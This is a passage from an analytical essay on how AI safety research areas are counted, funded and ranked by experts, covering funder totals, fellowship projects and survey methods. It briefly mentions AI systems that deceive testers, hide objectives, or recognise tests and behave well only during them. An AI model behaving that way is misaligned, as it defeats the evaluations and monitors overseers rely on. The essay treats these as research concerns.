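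Companies also keep some research private, so Delaney and colleagues considered companies' incentives to do each kind. They asked whether the research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Research on human feedback does well on all three. Research on power-seeking may make a model less useful, because customers want models that can pursue a goal persistently. Delaney and colleagues didn't expect companies' incentives to grow much in three areas with few or no papers: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They thought progress in these areas might be slow without outside support.

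Two years later, the prediction looks partly right. The 2025 Shallow Review has entries that roughly match the categories:

| Category in the IAPS count | Company papers, 2022–2024 | Closest entries in the 2025 review | Outputs from anyone, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 | Iterative alignment | 18 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Reverse engineering, sparse coding | 77 |
| Safety by design | 2 | Three agendas under "safety by construction" | 13 |
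| Model organisms | 1 | Emergent misalignment | 17 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Theory and tools for aligning multiple AIs | 24 |
| Control | 0 | Control | 22 |

The last column includes work by universities and non-profits, so it can't show what companies alone did. Safety by design was still a small area, as expected, but there was more work on model organisms than expected. Emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely, hardly existed as a topic in 2024. Companies also took part. Anthropic, for example, built the model whose hidden objective four teams tried to find in the experiment that Reis and La Cava cite. Delaney and colleagues had suggested that companies might avoid model organisms because evidence of bad behaviour could lead to regulation. A commenter objected that this depends on the results, since repeated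 failures to produce a misaligned model would weaken the case for regulation.

The clearest development in multi-agent safety came in June 2026, when Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a call for proposals worth up to $10 million, together with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google.org and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The money is for realistic test environments, research on how networks of agents fail, the security of the systems agents use to identify and trust one another, and ways to monitor large groups of agents. Google DeepMind said it had focused over the past decade on making individual models more capable, helpful and safe, and that most safety evaluations still examine models in isolation, which supports the finding that there was a gap in multi-agent safety.

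Google DeepMind had also begun to do such research itself. The call, as posted in Technion's *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), lists the company's paper *Distributional AGI Safety* as one of three that inspired it. Delaney and colleagues had expected little change in incentives in this area. The company probably took an interest because companies now sell agents that will interact with other companies' agents.

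Yet the call also fits their view that such work needs outside support. It is for academics and independent researchers, with foundations and a government agency sharing the cost. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* explains why companies might do too little on their own. Today one actor usually runs a whole team of agents, but agents from different actors increasingly share infrastructure. If two companies' agents cause harm together, neither company has the full incentive to prevent it. Grants run up to $1 million, so the call could fund as few as ten large projects. As of November 1, 2026, the funders had not announced any grants.

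Delaney and colleagues left control off their list of areas that might progress slowly without outside support, even though it had no papers. A commenter asked why, since the incentives seemed weak there too. Control had become one of the larger agendas by the 2025 review, though much of the early work came from Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory.

Three predictions are too few to establish whether this method works. The report's code and list of papers are public, so someone could repeat the search for the two years since July 2024 and see what the companies themselves published. Even then, a prediction might turn out wrong because funders had read the report and filled the gap, although nothing indicates that the report prompted the multi-agent call.

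Delaney and colleagues warned that their count was not enough to identify good funding opportunities. A funder would also need to know how promising each area is, whether work on it could do harm and who is best placed to do that work. Delaney and Guest later argued in *AI Companies' Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps* that governments and philanthropists should fill the gaps. That conclusion is reasonable for multi-agent safety, where companies would bear only part of the harm, but less obvious for safety by design, which companies might be neglecting because they doubt that it will work.

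### Where new researchers train

Fellowship projects are an early sign of where researchers will work next. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) collects projects and mentors from the public lists of four programmes, MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and tags each with its research themes. Garg regards each project as a bet by the senior researcher who offers it, and wanted to see where the field was betting on new researchers.

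The number of mentors an agenda has could matter more than its current number of staff. If fellowships produce 2,000 graduates in a year and only one in ten stays in full-time technical research, that adds 200 people, a third of the 2025 technical total. So an agenda with many mentors may grow quickly, and one with none may struggle to replace people who leave. Agent foundations has too few people to offer many mentors.

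Counting projects from a list can also distort the picture. SPAR (2026) listed 137 projects for the spring and gave many of them several tags. One project, at the University of California, Berkeley, aimed to detect signs of deception inside a model before it acts, and was tagged as alignment, control and mechanistic interpretability. If an analyst counts such projects in full under each tag, the shares add up to more than 100%. The list also includes work outside alignment, such as a project on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Unless the analyst weights projects by number of participants, a project with one participant counts as much as a project with five.

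Fellowships last a few months, which suits experiments on existing models better than slow theoretical work. A shortage of theory projects might therefore reflect the format rather than the views of senior researchers. Data on what participants do afterwards would be more informative. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* introduces a dataset of more than 600 alumni that could help, but leaves open how many still work in AI safety after one, two or three years. A funder with that figure for each agenda could tell whether interpretability fellows become interpretability researchers or use the most widely available training to enter the field.

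### Following the money

Funding figures should reveal priorities more directly than papers do, because money spent on one agenda is not available for another, but they are harder to find. The 2024 Shallow Review aimed to show funders how much each agenda had already received, but this proved difficult, and the 2025 edition doesn't collate funding.

The best public source on funding is probably Trace, a database launched in August 2026 by Manifund, a platform for small grants. According to *Announcing Trace*, it began with $2.8 billion in AI safety funding from more than 700 funders, going back to 2003. By November it had reached $3.5 billion. Manifund's *Trace* warns that most cause-area labels were assigned by AI and may be wrong, and that some totals for funders who don't report their grants are guesses. For one fund, Trace estimates a total of $47 million but can itemise only 9% of it.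 The database is useful for finding out who supports an organisation, but it can't yet show how much funding interpretability receives compared with multi-agent safety.

Totals by funder are easier to estimate. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) combines public records, job advertisements and private communications, and gives these figures as of November 1, 2026:

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected for 2026 ($ million) |
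|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | about 17 | 53 |

Together these funders expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, more than three times the total for 2025. Much of it will not go to alignment research, since several of the funders also support policy, training or protection against misuse. The table omits most government money and what companies spend on their own safety teams.

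Many of the entries are rough. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate based on its statement in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes defences against biological and cyber attacks. By November it had not published a list of the grants. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since removed.

Coefficient Giving's own figures are firmer, and they show that a public grants list can mislead. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and field-building. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. The 2025 figure is lower than the one in the table because Manifund used the totals of two funds with a wider scope. When Manifund's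 bulletin came out, the public lists for those funds showed only $287 million for 2026. Anyone relying on them would have concluded that Coefficient Giving was cutting back, when it was on course to almost triple its commitments.

Commitments also differ from spending. Coefficient Giving committed more than $70 million to Redwood Research for the next two years, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. Counting both grants fully in 2026 would overstate funding for that year and understate it for later years. To compare money with staff, an analyst should spread each grant over its term, where the term is public.

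A time lag makes the comparison even harder. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces 18 research directions through 323 events since 2005, finds that money and research attention rarely coincide and that one tends to follow the other by years. A well-funded agenda with few papers may therefore be new.

### The Resolution grant and what concentration means

A single grant can now change the portfolio substantially. In July 2026 Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant so far. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the rest depends on successful hiring and computing needs. Resolution wants to combine theory with rigorous experiments, either to gain more confidence that alignment methods work or to find out why they don't. The grant process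 took six weeks from the first conversation.

The grant is 16 times the maximum for the multi-agent call and two and a half times the total that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended across 115 grants in its main 2026 round. It probably makes the older figures for theoretical work obsolete. A count of eight people in agent foundations was fair for that part of the field in 2025, but one organisation with this budget could employ many times that number on related questions.

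How concentrated is the funding as a whole? Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the table's total in 2025 and an expected 54% in 2026. Economists often summarise such a distribution by squaring each funder's share and adding the squares. The inverse of that sum,

N = 1 / Σ sᵢ²,

where sᵢ is the share of funder i, is the number of equally large funders that would be just as concentrated. Five equal funders give N = 5. For the funders in the table, N is about 1.8 in 2025 and 3.0 in 2026. Philanthropy for AI safety is therefore becoming less concentrated even as its largest member grows very quickly, though thirteen funders still amount to only about three.

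The trend depends on estimates for the newer funders. If the OpenAI Foundation gave $130 million instead of $250 million, Coefficient Giving's share would be 58%. The funders also overlap. Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, is providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and has contributed to Lightcone Commons. Counting those sums with Coefficient Giving's raises the 2026 share only to about 56%.

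Having several donors doesn't guarantee several independent judgements. The Alignment Project, run by Britain's AI Security Institute, is backed by governments, companies and philanthropists, and had raised £27 million when the institute published *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* reports that the company gave the project $7.5 million, and argues that alignment needs independent research and ideas from outside the leading companies. The fund supports such research, but all its backers share one selection process. Conversely, one funder can contain several points of view. Coefficient Giving has a team that plans for transformative AI within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different arrival dates.

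A dominant funder has advantages. It can give an agenda critical mass, and it has less need to guess what other funders will do. It can also act quickly. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

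The main drawback of relying on one main funder is that its mistakes affect much of the field at once. If Coefficient Giving wrongly dismisses an agenda, the remaining funders have about $850 million in 2026 to correct the mistake, but none of them could easily replace a grant the size of Resolution's. Coefficient Giving is currently Resolution's only funder, though Resolution hopes to raise money elsewhere. Researchers may also avoid ideas that they expect the main funder to dislike, and a list of grants would not show the projects they never proposed.

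Large grants also save staff time, which biases funders towards them. Coefficient Giving calls staff time the main limit on its impact, and expects to reject many good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. One $20 million grant is much less work than a thousand grants of $20,000. *We're building grantmaking.ai* argues that the established funders are suited to large grants and people they already know, and that many independent researchers and new projects fall below their threshold. It was promoting its own platform for small grants, but there is clearly demand for them. The platform's first round received 581 applications and funded 33, with an average grant of about $30,000. The low acceptance rate might mean that many good projects lack money or that most of the applications were weak.

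Some large organisations also begin with small grants. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) gives the example of Timaeus, which studies how a model's internal structure develops during training. Timaeus started in August 2023 with $143,000 from four people who had been given budgets by Manifund, and it later merged with Resolution. Manifund chose this example to raise money and doesn't say how many similar grants failed. Still, the example shows how a portfolio can depend on small funders for ideas that a large funder later expands.

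One source of small grants has shrunk while another has grown. The Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024 but only 20 in 2025, and closed in August 2026. The smaller Transformative AI Fund replaced it. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has made more than 1,200 grants worth about $9 million, nearly all in 2026. More than half of that money helps people change careers, and most of the other grants are very small. An independent researcher who needs two years to develop an unusual theory might still find few funders who offer the right amount.

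### When a salary no longer measures the work

Resolution plans to spend a good part of its grant on computing power, both for experiments and for AI systems that do some of the reasoning, an approach it calls "semiautomated" research. Coefficient Giving also encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets. In October 2026, the AI chipmaker NVIDIA pledged five years of computing power, which it valued at $250 million in total, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

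Full-time equivalents (FTEs) don't measure computing budgets or the research done by AI systems. A hypothetical laboratory might have 20 researchers who cost $500,000 each and spend another $10 million on computing. If it doubles its computing budget the next year, its total spending rises by half and its AI systems may do much more of the research, but its headcount remains 20. Another laboratory with 20 researchers and almost no computing budget would look just as large in an inventory of people.

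The error will differ between agendas. Resolution argues that theoretical research suits automation because it offers more ways to check an answer than experiments that try to improve a score. A program can verify a proof, for instance, and AI systems can now make real progress on theory. If Resolution is right, effort on theory could grow much faster than the number of theorists. But a computer can check only whether a theorem follows from its assumptions. Someone still has to decide whether those assumptions describe a real AI system, which is what critics of agent foundations doubt most.

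Counting money instead of FTEs is also imperfect, because the price of AI work changes quickly. $1 million may buy very different amounts of research in 2026 and 2027. AI companies can also use their own models at cost, sometimes before anyone else has access, so a safety team at Anthropic might get much more help from AI than a university team with the same budget.

New data on people and spending may appear soon. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes a spring 2026 project for MATS that aims to estimate the headcount and annual spending of every AI safety organisation, almost entirely from public information. Its author calls it a snapshot from just before a flood of new funding. A later edition would be more useful for assessing agendas if it separated spending on staff from spending on computing. Headcounts would still be worth collecting, because people who can choose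 good questions and recognise a wrong answer may be harder to add than computing power.

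## Asking experts to rank research areas

Funders can't tell from an inventory of people and money where the next $10 million would do the most good, so those who want to know usually ask experts. The answer depends heavily on which experts they ask, how they word the questions and how they combine the replies.

### Four ways of asking

The simplest format is a one-off survey, in which each expert answers alone and the organisers average the answers. For example, researchers at MIT have asked experts to rank the risks of AI. A survey is cheap and can reach many people, but the experts don't learn why others disagree with them.

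In a Delphi exercise, a format RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, the organisers send everyone a summary of the answers, often with reasons, and each expert can revise. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous researcher to sway the group, and an expert who knows a fact the others have missed can change their minds. But people may also move towards the middle simply because they see they are in a minority, so a narrower spread in the last round is weak evidence that the group has learnt anything.

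Global health researchers have their own method, CHNRI, named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative. Rudan (2025), who led its development, reports in *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* that it became the most widely used way of prioritising health research within ten years. The organisers first fix the context, including the population, the date by which research should produce benefits and how much risk the funder will accept. Dozens of experts then propose research ideas, and the organisers merge duplicates, which typically leaves 100 to 200 ideas. Finally, the experts score each idea on about five criteria, such as whether researchers could answer the question and how much disease the answer could prevent.

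For each criterion an expert answers yes (1), no (0) or undecided (0.5), or leaves a blank if they don't know enough. If Y experts say yes, N say no and U are undecided, the idea's score on that criterion is

(Y + 0.5U) / (Y + N + U).

With 30 yeses, 10 noes, 6 undecided and 4 blanks, the score is 33/46, or 72%. The overall score is the average across the criteria, though funders or patients can give some criteria more weight.

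In the fourth format, expert elicitation, experts give numerical estimates instead of approval. In energy research, analysts ask engineers what a technology will cost in 2030 if governments spend a given amount on research and development. Each engineer gives a median estimate, a low estimate that the cost has a 10% chance of falling below, and a high estimate that it has a 10% chance of exceeding. The analysts then repeat the questions for larger budgets to learn how much the experts think extra money would achieve, which is what a funder most needs to know.

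### How many experts, and which ones

Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, tested how many experts a stable ranking needs. In an earlier exercise, 91 experts had scored 205 ideas for research on newborn health. Yoshida and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of these experts and compared each sample's top 20 ideas with the full group's. Two lists of 20 chosen at random would share about two ideas. Samples of 15 experts typically matched the full group on 12 of the 20, and samples of 55 matched on 15. Samples larger than 55 did little better. The ranking of all 205 ideas became stable at about 45 experts.

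These results show that a sample of 50 gives nearly the same answer as the 91 people it came from, but not that another 91 experts would agree or that any of them would be right. Yoshida and colleagues make a similar point about a Delphi study with only 23 experts. Its organisers had resampled the answers to imitate groups of 1,000 and 2,000 and concluded that the results were stable, but resampling the same 23 opinions can't show what other experts would think.

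The results depend on which experts are asked, as well as how many. In the newborn exercise, experts in low- and middle-income countries gave a median overall score of 72 out of 100, while those in high-income countries gave 57. The difference was larger for an idea's potential to reduce disease (54 against 32). Researchers and other scorers, such as health practitioners and programme managers, shared only 10 of their top 20 ideas. Some of that difference is probably chance, because only 30 of the scorers were not researchers.

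Funders can disagree with researchers' priorities. In 2009 the World Health Organization showed representatives of funding organisations 50 leading priorities from five CHNRI exercises. Sixteen representatives ranked the priorities by how likely their own agencies were to fund them, and divided an imaginary $100 among them. Rudan reported that their choices often differed from the researchers' and concluded that organisers should involve funders early.

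The energy studies provide the best measurements of how the choice of experts changes the answer. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence* (Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini, 2016) put the answers of 169 experts from 16 elicitations on a common scale. The elicitations covered nuclear power, solar power, biofuels, electricity from biomass, and carbon capture. Experts from universities and the public sector were generally less confident than those from companies, and Americans were less confident than Europeans.

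Nemet and colleagues measured confidence by dividing the gap between an expert's high and low estimates by the median. An engineer who gives a median cost of $80, a low of $50 and a high of $130 has a range of 1.0. In an earlier draft, they estimated that academics' ranges were about 12% wider than those of company experts, and that Europeans' were about 12% narrower than Americans'. The survey format made a larger difference, as experts gave ranges 33% wider in face-to-face interviews than online or by post, perhaps because an interviewer can prompt them to consider unlikely outcomes. Since experts tend to be overconfident, the wider ranges may well be more accurate.

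Different research teams can also reach different conclusions about the same technologies. *Too Early to Pick Winners* (Anadon, Baker and colleagues, 2016) compared three large elicitation efforts, by the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Harvard and the Italian research institute FEEM. Experts expected research to have diminishing returns and to lower the costs of most technologies by around 20%. Solar power and carbon capture showed some promise, but the three efforts disagreed so much that Anadon and colleagues thought a broad portfolio might be the best option. Ranking the technologies by average score would have hidden this disagreement.

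### The 2025 survey of AI researchers

The most detailed ranking of technical AI safety areas comes from IAPS, the think tank that had earlier counted companies' papers. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) listed 105 research areas in 20 categories, revised the list with help from about 15 experts, and invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people, about 10% of those invited, rated at least one area.

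Respondents marked their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The first, on importance, was that solving an area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers to each and multiplied the two averages, so the maximum score is 25. The ten highest scores were:

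| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
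| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Multi-agent metrics and tests | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| Multi-agent security | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| Measuring cyber threats from advanced AI | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
| Managing conflicts between values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |

The experts rated practical work on testing and monitoring highest. They also rated multi-agent safety highly, which supports the impression from the inventories that the area was a gap. Google DeepMind and its partners have since offered up to $10 million for multi-agent research, the same sum as in the survey question. By 2028 it may be possible to check whether the experts were right about what that much money can achieve.

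O'Brien and colleagues also list nine areas that respondents considered important but less tractable. Six concern security: controlling access to models, securing the supply chain, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), isolating models in protected hardware, detecting tampering, and preventing a model from copying itself elsewhere. The other three are understanding how language models reason, getting models to reveal what they know, and using weaker AI systems to train stronger ones safely. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger, longer programmes for such areas, particularly in security.

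"Intractable" is too strong a word for most of the nine areas. Only access control and self-copying, both at 2.75, scored below the neutral point of 3. Understanding how models reason scored 3.50 and ranks twelfth overall. More importantly, respondents considered only one budget. Their doubts about $10 million don't show whether $100 million would be enough, and an expert elicitation like those used for energy could have covered both amounts.

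Another 29 areas have no rank because fewer than three people rated their importance or tractability. They include every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, as well as tests of how far AI can automate AI research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists measures of such automation among its priorities, so an unranked area may still be important.

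### What one rating can do

The top area's importance score of 5.00 is the average of three ratings. If one of those raters had answered 3, the average would have been 4.33 and the product 4.33 × 4.25, or 18.42, dropping the area from first place to sixth. Even a 4 would have dropped it to third. Four people rated the area's tractability, so at least one of them skipped rating its importance. If that person had given it a 3, the area would have tied for fourth.

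A single rating has less effect when more people rate an area. Sixteen people rated the search for hidden abilities, so lowering one importance rating by two points would reduce its product by only 0.53. But the area would still fall from sixth to joint eighth, because the scores are so close together.

The problem also affects areas with more than three or four raters. Nine people rated the monitoring of AI agents, and it was among the five areas on which respondents agreed most. If we treat the nine as a random sample and their two sets of answers as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the area's product of 19.70 runs from about 17 to 22.5, a range that includes every score in the top 15. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as directional.

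The areas in the IAPS survey also had different raters, because respondents chose their own categories. An area could therefore rank highly because its few raters were generous. In a CHNRI exercise, everybody scores every idea, so a generous expert raises all the scores and hardly changes the order. The gap between rich and poor countries in the newborn exercise shows how much raters' generosity can differ.

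### Rating one's own field

O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written important papers in each area, and encouraged them to rate only the areas they knew. This gets informed answers, but people who have spent years on a problem usually believe that it matters and that they can make progress on it. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check how strong this bias was. The bias also weakens one of the more hopeful findings, that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions, since that area may often have been their own.

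If experts overrate their own fields, this could distort the ranking. The bias seems unlikely to be equal across fields, because some categories attract sceptics as well as believers. About ten people rated most of the theoretical areas, and several of them gave low marks. A future survey could ask respondents for their specialities and have each person rate some areas outside them, which would at least show where insiders' and outsiders' scores differ.

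The two-year horizon causes a separate problem for theoretical research. Embedded agency, the part of agent foundations that studies agents as parts of the world they reason about, ranked 59th of 76, and decision theory ranked 53rd. Supporters of these areas may expect useful results after ten years, but the tractability question doesn't count those results. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions put long-term research at a disadvantage.

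However, the time limit explains only part of the low ranking of decision theory and embedded agency. Even with the top area's tractability score of 4.25, decision theory would have risen only to about 22nd and embedded agency to 28th. Respondents also rated them as less important, at 3.70 and 3.55, even if researchers solved their core problems. Defenders of theory therefore have to answer the importance ratings as well as object to the time limit.

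### Adding neglectedness and cost

The IAPS score combines importance and tractability but leaves out neglectedness, or how little is already being done. Effective altruists, who try to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good, often use all three. In its exact form, the method breaks down the good that an extra dollar does:

good per extra dollar = (good ÷ share of problem solved) × (share solved ÷ proportional rise in resources) × (proportional rise ÷ extra dollar).

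The three factors are importance, tractability and neglectedness. Neglectedness is one divided by current spending. An extra $1 million raises spending by 50% in a $2 million field, but by only 1% in a $100 million field.

In 2022, Hendrycks and a co-author made an early attempt to apply this to AI safety. They gave research areas one to three dots each for importance, tractability and neglectedness, with reasons and criticisms. Adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to fool a model, got three dots for importance and two for tractability, but one for neglectedness because many researchers already worked on it. Research on making models averse to gaining power got three, two and three. Nobody was working on using AI for moral philosophy, which got three dots each for importance and neglectedness but one for tractability.

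The dot ratings were useful because they made the reasoning easy to challenge. But all three areas had the maximum for importance, so that factor didn't separate them. Three levels are also too few for neglectedness, because spending on two areas can differ by a factor of 50 while their dots differ by at most a factor of three. The scores were the judgement of two people, and Hendrycks was working on some of the areas.

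The IAPS question about an extra $10 million partly makes up for the missing factor, since a rater should expect the money to achieve more in a small field than in a crowded one. But the question doesn't cover whether someone else would pay for the work anyway, and companies and governments were already funding tests of dangerous capabilities in early 2025. O'Brien and colleagues consider this area underfunded relative to its importance, but respondents did not rate that directly.

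Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, include cost and existing work explicitly. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and RAND led this project. It covers security more than alignment, though the two overlap where the threat is an AI agent itself. Fourteen experts at a workshop scored 68 possible projects for importance, seven others estimated the effort each would take, and researchers searched for existing efforts. The formula is

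cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

On the unmerged scores, only one project, protocols for auditing AI companies and systems, is in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI ranks first for importance, with 46.89 points, but scores only 0.18 for cost-effectiveness. A hub for security guidance and training materials has only 8.75 points for importance but ranks first for cost-effectiveness, with 2.29.

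Keeping the two lists separate is helpful because a small foundation can start a resource hub, but only a government can adopt a deterrence strategy. The cost-effectiveness list is a poor guide to importance, however, because effort and existing work largely determine its order. Among the 20 projects with published scores, importance varies by a factor of about five, while the number it is divided by ranges from about 4 for the hub to more than 1,700 for protected hardware.

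Adding one to the number of existing efforts gives the newcomer an equal share of the project's value, but a funder needs to know how much value the newcomer would add. In the earlier example with all ten teams on agenda A, each team's share of the chance of success was 0.049, but the tenth team added only 0.006. The formula can therefore make crowded areas look better than they are.

### How the scale affects minorities

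Gekker and colleagues also converted the importance ratings from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to reflect the wording the experts had seen. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose ten experts all give project A a 4, while three of them give project B a 5 and seven give it a 3. A ranks higher on the original scale, with an average of 4.0 against 3.6, but B ranks higher on the converted scale, with 30.7 against 10.

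The conversion therefore favours projects that a minority considers vital, which may suit a search for neglected bets. But it also lets a single enthusiast greatly change a project's rank. Judging from the published figures, nine people scored the deterrence strategy. Four gave it a 5, two a 4, two a 3 and one a 2. If one of the four who gave it a 5 had given it a 4 instead, its score would have dropped by 10 points and it would have fallen from first to seventh.

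Another concern is that Irregular, whose staff helped to design the method, sells security testing and audits. Auditing protocols and specifications for security testing ranked second and third for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose this commercial interest, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check for bias. The experts may have chosen these projects on their merits, but a funder should want a second opinion from people who don't sell such services.

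Both panels rated protected hardware for AI models as very important but hard to achieve. It came fourth for importance in the security agenda but had the lowest published cost-effectiveness, and IAPS respondents gave it 4.57 for importance and 3.43 for tractability. This agreement is better evidence than a narrow lead in either ranking, although the panels may have shared members.

### Priorities by agreement

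The 2026 Singapore Consensus combines proposals from an international report on AI safety and from other priority lists, but does not score them. The draft went through several rounds of revision based on written and spoken comments. More than 100 people from 13 countries attended the main meeting in May 2026. The process resembles a Delphi exercise in its repeated feedback, but it did not include anonymous ratings.

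The result groups priorities under seven policy areas, including cyber misuse, child safety and loss of control. The priorities under loss of control include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and ways to verify AI systems that supervise other AI systems. The list is a good guide to what a broad group accepts as worthwhile. Agreement among competing companies and countries can also make it easier for governments to fund the work.

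Such a list doesn't show how strongly people agreed. A priority that everyone considered essential looks the same as one that nobody minded including. The list also doesn't show what the writers left out after objections, or what participants would give up to fund one more priority. A funder with $10 million could use it to justify almost any project in the seven areas.

Agent foundations is on none of the seven lists, but some small agendas are. One priority is to use non-agentic AI systems to guard agentic ones. This is close to the "Scientist AI" plan, which had only two outputs in the 2025 Shallow Review. Yoshua Bengio, the plan's best-known advocate, sits on the steering committee, which may have helped. An equally promising idea without a famous supporter would probably have been less likely to make a list.

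Asking an AI model is an easy but risky way to seek further support for experts' rankings. *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, a CHNRI exercise with 42 scorers, compared the experts' priorities with ChatGPT's and took the match as support for its conclusions. A language model has learnt from much the same literature as the experts, so it will tend to overlook the same things.

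### When a ranking helps

Expert rankings are most reliable for coarse sorting. In the IAPS survey, the analysis of loss landscapes, a topic in the mathematics of how models learn, came last with a product of 4.67. Only three experts rated it, but it would still have been in the bottom two if one of them had rated its importance two points higher. A funder can reasonably conclude that these experts didn't see it as a priority for preventing severe harm, even though the order of the top ten is largely noise.

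That order may not matter much. Giving $10 million to each of the top 15 areas would cost $150 million, slightly less than Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. A funder of that size could support all 15 and would gain more from knowing which of them might fail together. O'Brien and colleagues count nine that emphasise evaluation, detection or monitoring. If models learn to recognise tests and behave well only during them, several of the nine could fail at once. Experts who rate one area at a time have no way to report this shared risk.

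Neglected bets are harder to find with a ranking, because averaging can make an area that experts disagree about look mediocre. Twelve people rated work on AI architectures that researchers could verify to be safe, and they disagreed about it more than about any other area in the survey. Its averages of 3.92 and 3.33 put it 45th, among areas that most raters considered middling. An area that six people rate 5 and six rate 1 has the same average as one that all twelve rate 3, but only the first might be a neglected bet.

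Suppose three quarters of experts think an agenda has no chance of working and the rest think it has a 20% chance. A funder who trusts them all equally should give it a 5% chance. In the ten-team example, an unrelated agenda needed only about a 4% chance to deserve the tenth team, so the funder should support this one even though most experts consider it hopeless. A survey that asked experts whether each agenda was promising would probably have ranked it near the bottom.

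Funders who want to find such agendas should therefore ask for probabilities and reasons, and look at the spread of answers as well as the average. They could also reserve some money for areas that a few experts strongly support and can defend in detail. More raters won't solve the problem for the smallest agendas. A stable ranking may take 45 to 55 raters, and the 2025 list of organisations had eight people in agent foundations, so most of the raters for that area would have to be outsiders.

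## Comparing research with the need for it

An area with few papers, few researchers and low ratings from experts may still have all the research it needs. In *The neglected heart of science policy*, Sarewitz and Pielke (2007) treat research as a supply of knowledge and the goals people want to reach with it as a demand, and ask whether the two match. On this view, a gap is a question that research could answer, whose answer would help someone act, and that nobody is working on. A map showing little research in an area addresses only the last of these conditions.

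Supply and demand can fail to match in two ways. Sometimes people would use a piece of knowledge that nobody produces. For example, a regulator might be willing to block any model that deceives its testers but have no reliable test for deception. More research could help in such cases. In other cases the knowledge exists but people can't or don't use it. If a company already has a good monitor for its AI agents but leaves it off to save money, a more accurate monitor will probably change nothing. Sarewitz and Pielke give the example of AIDS. A large research effort from the late 1980s soon led to effective drugs, but when Sarewitz and Pielke wrote, 90% of people with the disease had no reasonable prospect of receiving them.

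Sarewitz and Pielke's main case is climate science. The United States spent more than $25 billion on its climate research programme between 1989 and 2003, and scientific bodies largely set the agenda. Sarewitz and Pielke held a workshop on carbon cycle research that brought researchers and officials together with people who might use the research in city planning, energy, farming and emissions trading. Most of these users said they had gained little or nothing from recent advances, and the one exception worked on emissions trading. A single workshop is weak evidence, and it didn't show whether the right knowledge was missing or existed but wasn't being used. But it was a cheap way to find out that something was wrong. A funder could hold a similar workshop for alignment and ask the people who approve model releases, or who buy AI agents for their companies, which research result would change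 their next decision.

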